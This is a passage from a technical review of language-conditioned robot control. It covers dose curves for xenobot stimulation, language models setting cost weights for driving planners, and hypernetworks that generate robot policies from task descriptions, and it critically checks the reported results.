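P = σ((log d − μ)/τ)

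where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number μ is the logarithm of the pulse length at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how gradually the curve rises. For behaviours that shorter pulses favour, the sign inside σ is reversed and the curve falls.

The curve for stopping can be worked out from two values in the first table, 0.35 at 60 seconds and 0.76 at 240 seconds. The inverse of σ is log(P/(1 − P)), which gives −0.62 for 0.35 and 1.15 for 0.76. So

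(log 60 − μ)/τ = −0.62 and (log 240 − μ)/τ = 1.15

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (log 4)/τ = 1.77, so τ is about 0.78. Then μ is about 4.58, the logarithm of 97, so a pulse of 97 seconds has an even chance of stopping a xenobot. The same curve gives a probability of 0.02 at 5 seconds, which matches the table.

Le and colleagues trained the network on 114 of the instructions, each paired with the xenobots it could apply to. The target for each pair was the measured label in one version and the judge's score divided by 100 in another. They also tried a network that returned a pulse length directly, without a curve. Its choices had an estimated 0.58 chance of success, compared with 0.76 with the curve, and its output could not indicate how uncertain a choice was.

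They then tested the network on instructions and xenobots that it had not been trained on. The system chose the pulse length with the highest predicted probability. Its choice was correct for all 26 new instructions about the three behaviours that the pulse controls, in each of five training runs, whichever target they had used. Its probabilities predicted the behaviour of individual xenobots less precisely. Given one xenobot that had shown the requested behaviour and one that had not, the network gave the first a higher probability about 76% of the time.

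Replacing the measured labels with the judge's scores barely changed that figure (0.758 against 0.761), so the scores can be used as labels for these behaviours. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the xenobots, since even the pulse length itself separates those that stopped from those that kept moving only 83% of the time.

The 26 correct choices are a less demanding result than they may seem, because the system always chooses either 1 second or 330 seconds. A curve that only rises or only falls has its highest point at one end of the range. Tossing a coin would get about 13 right. "Keep it moving" and "make it faster" both lead to the 1-second pulse. By the table's estimates, "slow it down but keep it moving" would too, because that outcome is also most likely after a short pulse. In practice, the user can choose between a pulse that usually stops the xenobot and one that usually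 doesn't.

### Negation and the choice of encoder

Ten of the 26 new instructions contained a negation, such as "never let it come to rest", and the system chose the right end of the range for all ten. When Le and colleagues replaced nli-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained on contradictions, with the general-purpose all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the system got only 17 or 18 of the 26 instructions right, including 5 of the 10 with a negation.

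Six of the ten negated instructions ask the xenobot to keep moving and two ask it to move faster, so eight call for the short pulse. A network that answered every negation with a short pulse would score eight out of ten. Only the two instructions that call for a long pulse would reveal this shortcut. One of these is "don't let it keep swimming". The standard network handled it correctly, but a version with further training of the encoder got it wrong in every run, as did a simpler linear network trained on the measured labels.

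Research on other encoders suggests why such a sentence is difficult. *Similarity Is Not Logic (2026)* found that in encoders that match text with images, adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a similar direction for different concepts. *The Sound of Absence (2026)* found that in encoders for text and sound, negating part of a description moved the embedding only 30% as far as naming a different sound. A trained network can learn to respond strongly to a small, consistent shift, even if the shift barely affects a plain comparison of embeddings.

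But a linear network responds to the same shift in the same way, whatever the sentence negates. If "not" pushes "do not stop it" towards short pulses, it also pushes "don't let it keep swimming" towards short pulses, which is wrong. This may explain part of the linear network's mistake, but it can't explain all of it, because a linear network trained on the judge's scores got all ten right.

The comparison between the two encoders does not isolate the effect of training on contradictions. The general-purpose encoder is smaller and produces 384 numbers instead of 768. It was also trained on some contradictions, since the model card for Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* lists 277,230 sentence pairs from the standard inference data sets among its 1.17 billion training pairs.

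A fairer comparison would use a general-purpose encoder built on MPNet, the base network of the encoder Le and colleagues chose. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. It placed "Global warming is real" slightly closer to "Global warming is a hoax" than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". On a search test built around negation, it ranked 8% of the items correctly, while guessing would get 25%. Further training on sentences paired with their negations raised this to 41%. Since the base network stayed the same, this supports Le and colleagues' explanation that the training matters.

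Le and colleagues wrote all the instructions themselves and decided which behaviour each one requested. They consider this the main uncertainty in their results. Other people might phrase requests in ways the researchers did not think of, or mean something different by "calm it down".

### Requests that the pulse cannot meet

An advantage of the dose curve is that it allows the system to refuse. Le and colleagues propose a rule in which the user names a target probability and the system returns the shortest pulse that reaches it:

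d = exp(μ + τ·log(P/(1 − P)))

The system refuses a request if the required pulse is longer than the longest one in the archive, about 330 seconds. With the values above, an 80% chance of stopping the xenobot requires a pulse of about 288 seconds, so the system can accept. A 90% chance requires about 540 seconds, and the curve reaches only 0.83 at 330 seconds, so the system should refuse.

This rule would also let the interface produce more than just short and long pulses, because pulse length would vary with the target. Nobody has tested the rule, since that would require new experiments.

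Which requests the system refuses depends heavily on the curve it uses. The curve fitted to the judge's scores reaches only 0.73 at 330 seconds, because the judge gives borderline xenobots middling scores. A system using that curve would refuse the 80% request as well. But 17 of the 19 xenobots (89%) with pulses above 220 seconds did stop. With so few xenobots, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%, so a 90% chance may be achievable.

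A more serious problem is that the rule checks whether an outcome is likely, not whether the pulse causes it. About 83% of xenobots kept their turning direction regardless of the pulse's length. A user who asked for xenobots to keep their turning direction, with a target of 80%, would get a pulse and probably a satisfactory result, but the pulse would not have caused that result.

For the request "Stop it, then let it move again", the curve covers only xenobots that did stop, and among those, restarting was most likely after short pulses. A system that followed the curve would choose a 1-second pulse, with an estimated 92% chance of success, although a pulse that short almost never stops a xenobot within ten minutes. A working system would have to refuse this request, however high the estimated chance of success, because the pulse does not control the behaviour. It could identify such requests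 using the analysis of which behaviours depend on the pulse.

Many robots lack even an imperfect rule for refusing instructions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robot arms whose policies turn camera images and language directly into movement. When they asked two of these policies for impossible actions, the arm completed some other task in 61 to 73% of trials. The training demonstrations always show a robot carrying out a task, so the policies have no examples of holding still. Extra training with such examples stopped the arm from completing tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but the arm still started to move when the instruction described something impossible.

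Language models that plan for robots have a similar tendency, although instructions can reduce it. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) collected 6,069 requests that a robot should decline or ask about, such as handing over an object that isn't there. The best of six models declined 39% of them. Telling two models that they could decline, and giving examples, raised their rates from 15% and 18% to 89% and 94%. The collection has no requests that a robot should simply carry out, so these rates don't show how many reasonable requests the same prompt would make the models decline.

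Researchers could measure both kinds of error in the laboratory by giving new xenobots the pulses that the system chose, leaving others unstimulated for comparison, and trying some of the requests that it refused. The archive cannot replace such an experiment, even with a perfect judge. Huang and colleagues found that some driving policies improved on the data used to evaluate them but did worse in a city they had never encountered. An error-free judge with only the original data would have approved 8 of 15 such policies.

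## Changing how a car drives through the weights of its cost function

The xenobot system had only one number to set. The planner of a robot or car has a cost function with several terms, and a language model can set a weight for each. The terms usually stand for things people talk about, such as speed, smoothness and distance from others, so the model can match a request about driving style to particular weights. But the planner trades the terms off against each other, so changing one weight may not have the effect its name suggests.

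### Robot tricks from a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, showed that a language model could produce complicated movements this way. Language models know little about motor commands, because few of the texts they learn from contain any. They know much more about outcomes, such as a robot standing up. Yu and colleagues therefore had the model set the numbers in a reward function of the form

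R = −Σ wᵢ·n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is the gap between the current state or action and a target ψᵢ, for example between the height of the robot's body and the height it should reach. The function n turns the gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. The researchers wrote the terms in advance, and the language model chose the targets and weights.

The system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 describes the movement by filling in a template, and in the second it turns that description into code that sets the reward. A planner called MuJoCo MPC then searches for actions that earn a high reward, replanning continually in a physics simulation. Users can watch the result and correct it. In one example, four instructions in a row got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

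The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for this robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. A baseline in which the language model wrote programs from a fixed set of skills handled 50%. The baseline had only three movement skills for each robot, so a longer list might have narrowed the gap. The template also helped, because without it the model often included a reward for an open drawer but left out the one for moving the hand to the handle.

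Yu and colleagues found that fixed terms made the system more stable but less flexible than one where the model writes the whole reward function. Their terms could not express a reward that changes over time, and they expected trouble with requests that are hard to spell out, such as "walk gracefully". Requests about driving are often hard to spell out too.

### A cleaning robot, a corridor and a model car

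Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023), in *ChatMPC*, left the cost function alone and adjusted a constraint, a rule that every plan must obey. Their simulated cleaning robot had to avoid vases and toys. A sentence encoder and a small classifier sorted each instruction into one of four classes: keep further from the vase, go closer to the vase, and the same two for the toy. Let h be the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a safety margin. The constraint is

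h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

With γ at its initial value of 0.4, the robot may reduce h by at most 40% in one step. The instruction "Separate from the vase" halves γ for vases, and an instruction to be less careful about the toy doubles it for toys. In simulation, the robot then passed further from the vases and closer to the toys.

Each instruction has a predictable effect on the constraint, but the published rule sets no upper limit on γ. If a user tells the robot twice to be less careful about the toy, γ rises to 0.8 and then to 1.6. At 1.6, the right-hand side is −0.6·h, so the constraint allows h to become negative and the robot may enter the safety margin. Miyaoka and colleagues doubled γ only once.

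*Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scoring method that the later car system uses. Language models struggle to choose good values for weights, so GPT-4o-mini instead rated the importance of each cost term from 0 to 10, and a program divided each rating by the average of all the ratings. The model directly set quantities with a physical meaning, such as the reference speed. An update took about three seconds.

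The method failed in two of ten attempts at "Be smoother". In those two, the model raised its ratings for the two smoothness terms but raised those for staying on the path even more. This lowered the smoothness weights, because each weight is a rating divided by the average of all five. For example, if all five ratings start at 5, every weight is 1. If the smoothness ratings then rise to 7 and the two path ratings to 9, while the fifth stays at 5, the average becomes 7.4 and the smoothness weights fall to 7/7.4, or about 0.95.

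In a simulated corridor with pedestrians, the instruction "Drive carefully" reduced the robot's average speed from 2.49 to 1.38 metres per second, but the robot passed closer to people, at a minimum distance of 0.15 metres compared with 0.22 by default. The difference is large compared with the variation over ten runs, so it is probably real. The standard cost function for following a path has no term for distance from people, so the language model may have been able to adjust only speed and smoothness. When the instruction specified a distance of at least 1.5 metres, the robot kept 1.16 metres away on average. It never hit anyone in these 60 runs, because the language model could not change the constraint on avoiding collisions.

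*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran the language model on board a one-tenth-scale car. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B took about 5.5 seconds per reply, while the planner kept driving with its existing settings. The model could change cost weights and constraints.

In simulation, the compressed model reduced the error on four instructions by an average of 46.8% compared with the default settings. It did best on holding a speed of 1.25 metres per second (86%) and reversing at 1 metre per second (71%), where the instruction includes a value that the model can copy into the interface. Keeping away from the walls improved by 33%. Despite the average improvement, the one request about comfort, "Reduce jerkyness!", did not work. Its result was 3.3% worse than the default, though the runs vary and such a small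 decline may be chance.

### From "I'm feeling dizzy" to six cost weights

The car planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* is the most detailed of these systems. It makes a new plan about ten times a second by averaging many simulated manoeuvres.

The car's cost function has six adjustable terms. Five penalise distance from the intended path, deviation from the reference speed, large steering angles, acceleration, and fast steering. The sixth is a soft penalty that grows with the predicted probability of a collision. When that probability exceeds 5%, the large fixed penalty that the language model cannot change also applies.

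The prompt for the language model, GPT-4o-mini, explains each term and gives some rules of thumb, for instance that fast steering requires lower steering penalties. The model must then answer in four parts:

1. It restates the intended behaviour and how the cost terms should serve it.
2. It gives a whole-number score for every term.
3. It sets the reference speed.
4. It describes the changes in everyday words, without mentioning weights or costs.

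Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the scores run from 1 to 10, but their published prompt allows 0. The difference could matter because a score of 0 for collision would switch off the soft penalty.

A program turns each score λ into a cost weight ω with the formula

ω = ω̂·λ/λ̄

where λ̄ is the average of the six scores and ω̂ is a constant that an expert has set for that term. The constants range from 0.1 for fast steering to 300 for leaving the intended path. They put the terms on a workable scale, so the model does not need to know that the planner measures them in different units.

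### The same collision score, two different penalties

The model gave collision a score of 5 for both "I'm feeling dizzy" and "We are very late, please be quick". The planner's soft collision weight is a constant, 100, multiplied by that score and divided by the average of all six scores. The average is 5.83 for the dizzy passenger, which gives a weight of about 86, and 4.33 for the late passenger, which gives about 115. The planner therefore penalises soft collision risk less when asked for a gentle ride than when asked to hurry.

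This happens because the model raises the scores for smooth acceleration and steering to suit a dizzy passenger. That raises the average score, which lowers every weight whose score stayed the same. To keep the collision weight at 100, the model would have had to raise the collision score from 5 to 6. It could not account for the rescaling because the printed prompt does not mention it.

The table shows the weights that reach the planner for four of the requests.

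| Request | Average score | Speed weight | Acceleration weight | Soft collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 5.83 | 1.89 | 0.60 | 86 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" | 5.33 | 2.89 | 0.47 | 94 |
| "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic" | 5.17 | 2.55 | 0.29 | 135 |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 4.33 | 4.57 | 0.23 | 115 |

A planner's choices depend mostly on the ratios between weights, so the lower collision weight does not by itself make the dizzy passenger's car more dangerous. The collision weight is about 45 times the speed weight for the dizzy passenger but only 25 times for the late one, so the planner is more cautious for the dizzy passenger when it trades collision risk against speed. But it is less cautious when the car has to turn sharply or brake hard to stay safe, because the penalties on those movements are higher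 for the dizzy passenger.

The soft penalty is also small. Below the 5% threshold, it adds at most 4.3 (0.05 × 86) to the cost of any predicted moment for the dizzy passenger and at most 5.8 for the late one. Above the threshold, the fixed penalty dominates. Still, the dizzy passenger's lower collision weight is an unintended side effect of dividing the collision score by the average. Dividing it by a fixed 5 would prevent this, because a score of 5 would then always give a weight of 100.

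### Requests for comfort and the rides that followed

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested the requests by simulating a car merging into a lane of moving traffic. Their measurements do not support their claim that requests for comfort led to lower acceleration and slower steering. The table gives the average size of each quantity and the time the car took to merge.

| Request | Steering rate (rad/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) | Time to merge (s) |
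|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 0.67 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 10.2 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.50 | 10.0 |
| "Be conservative" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 3.14 | 10.4 |
| "But don't be too slow" | 0.61 | 0.22 | 3.26 | 10.3 |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.52 | 10.0 |

According to the model's summary, the instruction "be conservative" would make the car drive more cautiously, with smoother acceleration and steering. The car did drive more slowly than under "drive normally", but it steered faster and accelerated harder. Its acceleration was as high as when the passenger was very late.

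In the translation step, the model seems to have changed the weights in the right direction. For "Be conservative", it scored the penalties on acceleration and fast steering at 6, up from 5 for normal driving, and both weights were still higher after rescaling. For the dizzy passenger, both weights were 28% higher than for normal driving. The execution step failed, because the higher penalties on acceleration and steering did not reduce either.

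Chance may be part of the explanation, since the planner works by random sampling. The published figures have no measure of spread, but a second set of runs gives a rough idea of the noise. In those runs, the passenger gave the same pairs of requests before the car moved. "Drive normally" led to nearly the same scores as before, but the steering rate was 0.57 instead of 0.62. The dizzy passenger's ride differed from normal driving by no more than that, so the difference could be noise. The difference for "Be conservative" is larger, though one run is not enough to be sure of it.

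Average acceleration is also an imperfect measure of comfort. A dizzy passenger may care more about sudden jolts, which could have become rarer while the average rose. The published measurements do not include jolts or peak acceleration. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues instead use the distance travelled as an indicator of smoothness, and it did fall for the gentler requests. But in every run, the distance equals the average speed multiplied by about 14.8 seconds, so it carries no information about smoothness.

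Speed varied only slightly with the requests, from 3.14 metres per second for "Be conservative" to about 3.5 for the hurried requests. The very late passenger's request doubled the reference speed to 20 metres per second, but the car went only 0.02 metres per second faster than in normal driving and merged no sooner. Its steering rate was 37% higher, so the passenger got a rougher ride without any benefit. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues reasonably explain that the surrounding traffic held the car back.

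These results come from one merging scene, and the other main experiment used one motorway ramp. The researchers wrote the requests themselves and did not ask passengers to judge the rides.

### A collision after a false description

In the ramp experiment, another vehicle would not give way, so the car had to let it pass before joining the lane. The language model set the weights from a description of the scene, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues compared two descriptions. The first included an instruction for the car to put safety before progress. With the resulting weights, the car kept its distance and merged safely but was slow to pick up speed afterwards.

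The second description said that the car had already joined the lane, the path ahead was clear, and there was no immediate risk of a collision. The researchers applied the resulting weights from the start of the manoeuvre, when none of this was true, and the car collided with the other vehicle. When they used the first description before the merge and the second after it, the car yielded and then accelerated as intended.

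The paper attributes the crash to a cost function that did not prioritise collision risk. But the six scores for the second description average exactly 5, and the collision score was 5, so the soft collision weight was 100, the expert's own value for safe driving. The first description had raised it to 150. The speed weight differed more, at 3.08 for the second description and 1.24 for the first. The crash therefore required only a higher speed weight, not an unusually low collision weight.

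The fixed penalty was also active but did not prevent the crash. The published account does not explain why, but there are at least two ways it could fail. The penalty depends on predicted risk, so it has no effect if the model predicts that the other driver will give way. It also has no effect if it adds the same amount to the cost of every candidate plan, because the planner chooses between plans by the differences in their costs. In that second case, a constraint of the kind used in *Hey Robot!* would leave the planner with no acceptable plan, and an emergency stop could then take over, though the constraint would still depend on the predictions.

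The language model appears to have set the weights correctly for the description it received, but that description was false. In everyday use the description would have to come from the car's cameras and other sensors, so an error in perception could change the driving style at the wrong moment.

### What a passenger can check by reading a summary

The passenger has to confirm the model's summary before the weights change, so they can catch a misread request. If the model interpreted "I'm feeling dizzy" as a medical emergency that called for rushing to a hospital, the passenger would see that in the summary before the car sped up.

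The experiments do not show this happening. In the four published conversations, the model's first summary fits the request, but the simulated passenger rejects it, usually because the researchers scripted a change of mind, as in "No, I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally". These conversations show that the model can revise a proposal, but they don't measure how often passengers would notice a real misunderstanding.

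A summary can also be ambiguous. One passenger asked the car to be super fast and then, before the change took effect, to keep it safe in heavy traffic. According to the second summary, the target speed had gone up slightly. It was now 12 metres per second, higher than the 10 used for normal driving but lower than the 15 that the model set for the first request alone. The passenger could not tell from the summary which of these two speeds the new one was being compared with.

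Asking the passenger to confirm a summary does not help when the summary matches what the passenger wants but not the weights. In the two failures of "Be smoother" in *Hey Robot!*, a summary based on the model's ratings would have said that the robot would move more smoothly, although the rescaled weights favored the opposite. Confirmation also does not help when the weights are right but the car does not drive as the summary described, as seems to have happened with "Be conservative".

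Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that explanations written by language models may be unfaithful, and do not claim to have solved this. Their remedy is to let passengers make new requests at any time while the car is driving. This is a good remedy for faults that do no lasting harm and that passengers can feel and complain about without knowing anything about cost weights, such as going too slowly or taking corners too sharply.

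Passenger feedback is a poor way to handle collision risk, because a passenger may not notice anything unusual until it is too late. In *Hey Robot!*, the same language model needed about three seconds for an update. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 90 metres in that time, and the passenger must still read and confirm the new summary. Complaints also do not identify the cause of a problem. Repeating "be gentler" may only raise the smoothness scores further, although higher smoothness penalties did not produce a smoother ride in the merging scene.

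### Checking the driving instead of the description

Baumann and colleagues automated part of the checking by giving a language model two seconds of driving data and the user's instruction, and asking whether the car was doing what the user wanted. If not, the model wrote a correction for the module that sets the weights. The compressed on-board model was right in 87% of 1,600 cases when it had notes on what counts as normal, such as a speed of 5 to 7 metres per second. Without such notes, even the much larger GPT-4o reached only 82%. The researchers chose instructions that a program could label, such as "Drive faster than 3 m/s!", so the result is little evidence of how well the models would judge requests for comfort.

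Another approach is to measure how different planner settings drive before any passenger makes a request. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model only decides whether a request calls for an aggressive, normal or conservative style. The researchers had already simulated hundreds of planner settings, grouped them by how the car changed lanes, and picked three levels of intensity for each style. On a simulated Austrian motorway, average lane-change times ranged from 2.5 to 3.7 seconds in the aggressive style and from 5.2 to 6.2 seconds in the conservative one. Sideways acceleration was highest in the aggressive style and lowest in the conservative one, so a request for conservative driving did lead to smoother driving on average.

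The cost function is a coarser interface, and the model can still choose the wrong style. Seven language models classified direct commands correctly 93.6% of the time on average, but indirect ones, which leave the style unstated, only 71.8%. Showing them three similar examples raised these figures to 97.0% and 82.0%. Having the passenger confirm a summary would be useful, because most of the remaining errors are misread requests and the effect of style on the car's behaviour has been measured.

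Even measured labels may not carry over to a new road. Bi and colleagues ranked the settings in one scene by how far the car's behaviour departed from the average, and numbered the levels so that a higher one should express its style more strongly. On the motorway, which was a different scene, the highest of the three aggressive levels was the gentlest. Its lane changes took 3.7 seconds, compared with 2.5 at the lowest level. They have not yet tested the styles with drivers.

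Neither approach deals with requests that no available setting can meet. *DEMONSTRATE*, which derives a robot arm's cost function from sentence embeddings, compares the embedding of each step with those of the steps it learned from before the arm moves, and rejects the request if they are too different. Its examples covered movements of 4 to 12 centimetres. The arm opened a drawer by 8.9 centimetres when asked for 10, and the system rejected a request for 15. This check measures how similar a request is to the examples, which is not quite the same as whether the arm can carry it out. A car could use a similar check to show a message that it has no setting for avoiding potholes.

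When preferences are hard to put into words, the user could judge the driving directly. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, fit a planner's cost function to choices between pairs of recorded movements. In a simulation of three masses joined by springs, a function learned from 100 choices predicted 95% of new ones, compared with 83% for random weights. A formula made the choices in place of a person, so the test did not measure how consistent real people would be.

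A car could combine this with language by simulating the next stretch of road with the old and new weights and showing the passenger both rides. For "Be conservative", comparing just the acceleration figures from the two rides would have shown that the new settings were no smoother.

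## Generating a controller's network weights from a task description

A hypernetwork generates all or most of a policy's network weights from the embedding of a task description. The policy then runs without language input. Generating network weights changes much more than setting new cost weights, which leaves the rest of a planner unchanged.

Suppose a policy has a single network weight, w, and pushes a cart towards a target with a force of w times the remaining distance. A hypernetwork might set w to 0.5 for "go there gently" and to 2 for "go there quickly". A user could guess what this one weight does, but not what the 40,000 weights in a *TeNet* policy do.

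### Learning from demonstrations

In TeNet, a small hypernetwork turns the embedding from a frozen Llama-3 8B into the policy's network weights, θ. Bighashdel and Luck train the hypernetwork on recordings of an expert controller, each paired with a description of its task. The imitation loss is

L = −E[log π_θ(a | s)]

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the generated policy gives to the expert's action a in state s, and E is the average over the recordings. The loss is low when the policy would probably have done what the expert did. Training changes only the networks that produce θ, so a description that is new to the system also yields a complete policy.

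That policy may be a poor one, because descriptions of different tasks can be almost identical. "Move forward with target velocity 1.2 m/s" and the same sentence with 1.8 differ by one number, so their embeddings may be too close for the hypernetwork to separate. Bighashdel and Luck therefore add contrastive grounding, which ties each description to the movement it describes. A second encoder turns each demonstration into an embedding, and training minimises

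−log [ exp(sim(d, m)/β) / Σ exp(sim(d, m′)/β) ]

Here d is the embedding of the description, m is the embedding of the matching demonstration, and the sum runs over a set of demonstrations that includes the matching one. The function sim is cosine similarity, and β is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count.

Suppose β is 0.1, and a description has a similarity of 0.9 to its own demonstration and 0.8 to one other. The loss is 0.31. If the second similarity falls to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02, even though the first is still 0.9. Training therefore pushes mismatched pairs apart as well as pulling matching pairs together. A simpler version that only pulled matching pairs together generally did worse. Users don't need to supply demonstrations, because the second encoder is used only during training.

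TeNet needed grounding only for tasks it had not seen in training, such as running at a new speed or moving an object to a new place. Without grounding, it did worse on those tasks than Prompt-DT, which identifies each new task from a short expert demonstration.

### What TeNet's success rates measure

The table shows results on two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing an object.

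| System | What identifies the task | Success, 10 tasks | Success, 50 tasks | Policy's network weights | Control steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, small | Demonstration | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1 million | 557 |
| Prompt-DT, large | Demonstration | 0.74 | 0.58 | 39 million | 190 |
| Prompt-DT with a hypernetwork | Demonstration | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5 million | 462 |
| TeNet | Description | 0.99 | 0.98 | 40,000 | 9,300 |

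Adding a hypernetwork to Prompt-DT raised its success almost to TeNet's level, so the improvement comes mainly from giving each task its own network weights. Using language is convenient because nobody has to demonstrate the task. With ten fixed tasks, a description does little more than identify the task, and a task number might have worked as well.

The tests on unseen tasks depend more on language. For one pick-and-place task with varying positions, Bighashdel and Luck held out 10% of the variants for testing. The success rate on these rose from 0.80 with 50 training tasks to 0.99 with 1,600. They note that with more training tasks, each test task is probably closer to one the system was trained on. The result is good evidence that TeNet can interpolate between familiar tasks, but it does not show that TeNet can produce a new skill from a sentence.

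For a simulated runner, the training speeds came from a grid between 0.075 and 3 metres per second. The runner closely matched five unseen speeds within that range, but it ran at only about 3 metres per second when asked for 3.5.

Bighashdel and Luck attribute this to the physical limits of the runner's body. But the training speeds also stopped at 3, so a policy that imitates the demonstrations might not exceed that speed even if the body could. Training on speeds up to 2 and then asking for 2.5 would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, TeNet returns a policy for any sentence without warning the user, whereas the xenobot dose curve at least provides a basis for refusing a request.

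### Instructions that a camera can override

TeNet's policies receive a short list of numbers about the robot and nearby objects. A policy that instead receives camera images along with the instruction can learn to ignore the instruction. If a kitchen appears mostly in recordings of one task, the image alone is enough to predict the expert's actions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording instructions had little effect on several robot models because they tended to ignore the instructions completely.

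Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, try to prevent this by giving the instruction only to a hypernetwork and the camera images only to the policy it generates. The policy has about 740,000 network weights, and small errors in them can make a robot miss its grip. DISC therefore generates them in two stages. The first network produces a rough set of weights θ from the instruction's embedding e. A second then improves them over several rounds:

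θ_new = θ + f(θ, e)

The function f imitates the steps of ordinary training. It estimates how signals would pass through the policy, where errors would arise, and how to change the weights to reduce them. Everything in f is learned, so this stage requires no demonstrations or trial runs. Generating a policy takes about 16 milliseconds.

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, DISC succeeded in 94.3% of trials with new starting positions. It succeeded in 78.2% with only the rough weights and 77.7% with only the refinement. The large pretrained model π0.5 did slightly better overall, at 95.7%. But when asked to turn on a stove and put a frying pan on it, π0.5 succeeded in 30% and 60% of trials in two kitchens, compared with 92% and 96% for DISC. In the failure that Ren and colleagues illustrate, π0.5 put the pan on the stove without turning the stove on.

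Separating the inputs does not guarantee that the policy uses the instruction, although Ren and colleagues say that their design leaves no way to bypass it. The hypernetwork could learn to output nearly the same weights for several instructions, and the resulting policy could then choose a task from the picture. To prevent this, training has to include scenes in which the picture does not reveal the task.

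Their experiment with a real robot arm does include such scenes. Three fruits and three containers were always on the table, which gave nine possible instructions, so a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed in at most about one trial in nine. DISC succeeded in 86.4% of 270 trials, and Octo, which processes images and instructions together, succeeded in 78.5%, so both must have used the instruction. Ren and colleagues interpret Octo's failures as a sign that it relied on the picture, although they report that it often found the right place and then held the gripper at the wrong angle. A count of how often Octo chose the wrong fruit or container would be better evidence.

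The policies DISC generated from language alone succeeded in 0 to 3% of trials on four sets of tasks outside its training. They were still useful starting points for further training. With one demonstration per task and 50 training steps, success on one of the sets rose from 1.5% to 38.5%.

### Generating weights from a sentence and a picture

In *HyperVLA*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork on a much larger collection of robot recordings. It receives the instruction and the first camera image of each episode, and generates a policy of about 100,000 weights. The policy works on the output of an image encoder that has 86 million weights and is the same for every task. They include the first image because a small policy may be unable to handle the same instruction in many different-looking scenes.

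Hypernetworks are difficult to train, partly because of how their last layer works. Each policy weight is a sum

θᵢ = Σⱼ eⱼφᵢⱼ

where the eⱼ are the numbers in an internal embedding of the task and the φᵢⱼ are the weights of the last layer. A training step changes each φᵢⱼ in proportion to eⱼ. The resulting change in θᵢ is therefore Σⱼ eⱼ² times as large as if the policy had been trained directly. HyperVLA's embedding has 128 numbers with an average square of 1, so its steps would be 128 times too large. Dividing the embedding by √128 corrects this.

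The derivation assumes the simplest training method. Xiong and colleagues used a more complicated one, but the correction still helped. Without it, the success rate on two unseen tasks fell from 39% to 19% for stacking cubes and from 52% to 31% for putting an aubergine in a basket.

These rates are far above DISC's 0 to 3%, though the benchmarks differ and HyperVLA had much more varied training data. OpenVLA, a 7.6-billion-parameter model that processes the instruction at every step, scored 34% and 65% on the same two tasks. HyperVLA's results varied considerably between training runs, so the two models are about equally good at these tasks. HyperVLA takes 4 milliseconds per step, compared with 482 for OpenVLA.

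Most of HyperVLA's failures were inaccurate grasps, such as closing the gripper just above the object. All the tests were in simulation.

### The same task in different words

Users will rarely type the exact sentences in the training data. Bighashdel and Luck trained TeNet on ten plain descriptions of each of ten tasks, then tested it on rewordings. Success fell from 0.99 to 0.95 with moderately complex rewordings and to 0.89 with more complex ones. With BERT as the encoder instead of Llama, success fell from 0.99 to 0.89 and 0.82, respectively.

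An average success rate of 0.89 across ten tasks could mean that every task fails occasionally or that one task always fails. For robot models that process the instruction at every step, changing a single phrase can greatly change the success rate. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always succeeded with "switch on the stove" but succeeded only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Yet in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), rewording the names of objects changed π0.5's average success rate over 13 tasks by no more than 0.05. A user with one important task needs to know how the system handles the phrase they will use.

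DISC appears to be more sensitive to wording than Octo, although Ren and colleagues present their test with reworded instructions as evidence that DISC understands what instructions mean. They retrained both systems on 50 phrasings of each task and tested them on ten new ones. On LIBERO-90, DISC's score fell from 94.3% with fixed instructions to 85.4%, while Octo's fell from 84.7% to 80.6%. DISC still scored higher, but it lost 8.9 points compared with Octo's 4.1. On a second benchmark, both lost less than half a point.

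A small drop in performance after rewording may also mean that the controller ignores its instructions. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), neither rewording nor instructions for a different task had much effect on a policy called ACT, probably because it ignored the instruction. A useful test of wording therefore includes both rewordings, which should leave the behaviour unchanged, and instructions for a different task, which should change it.

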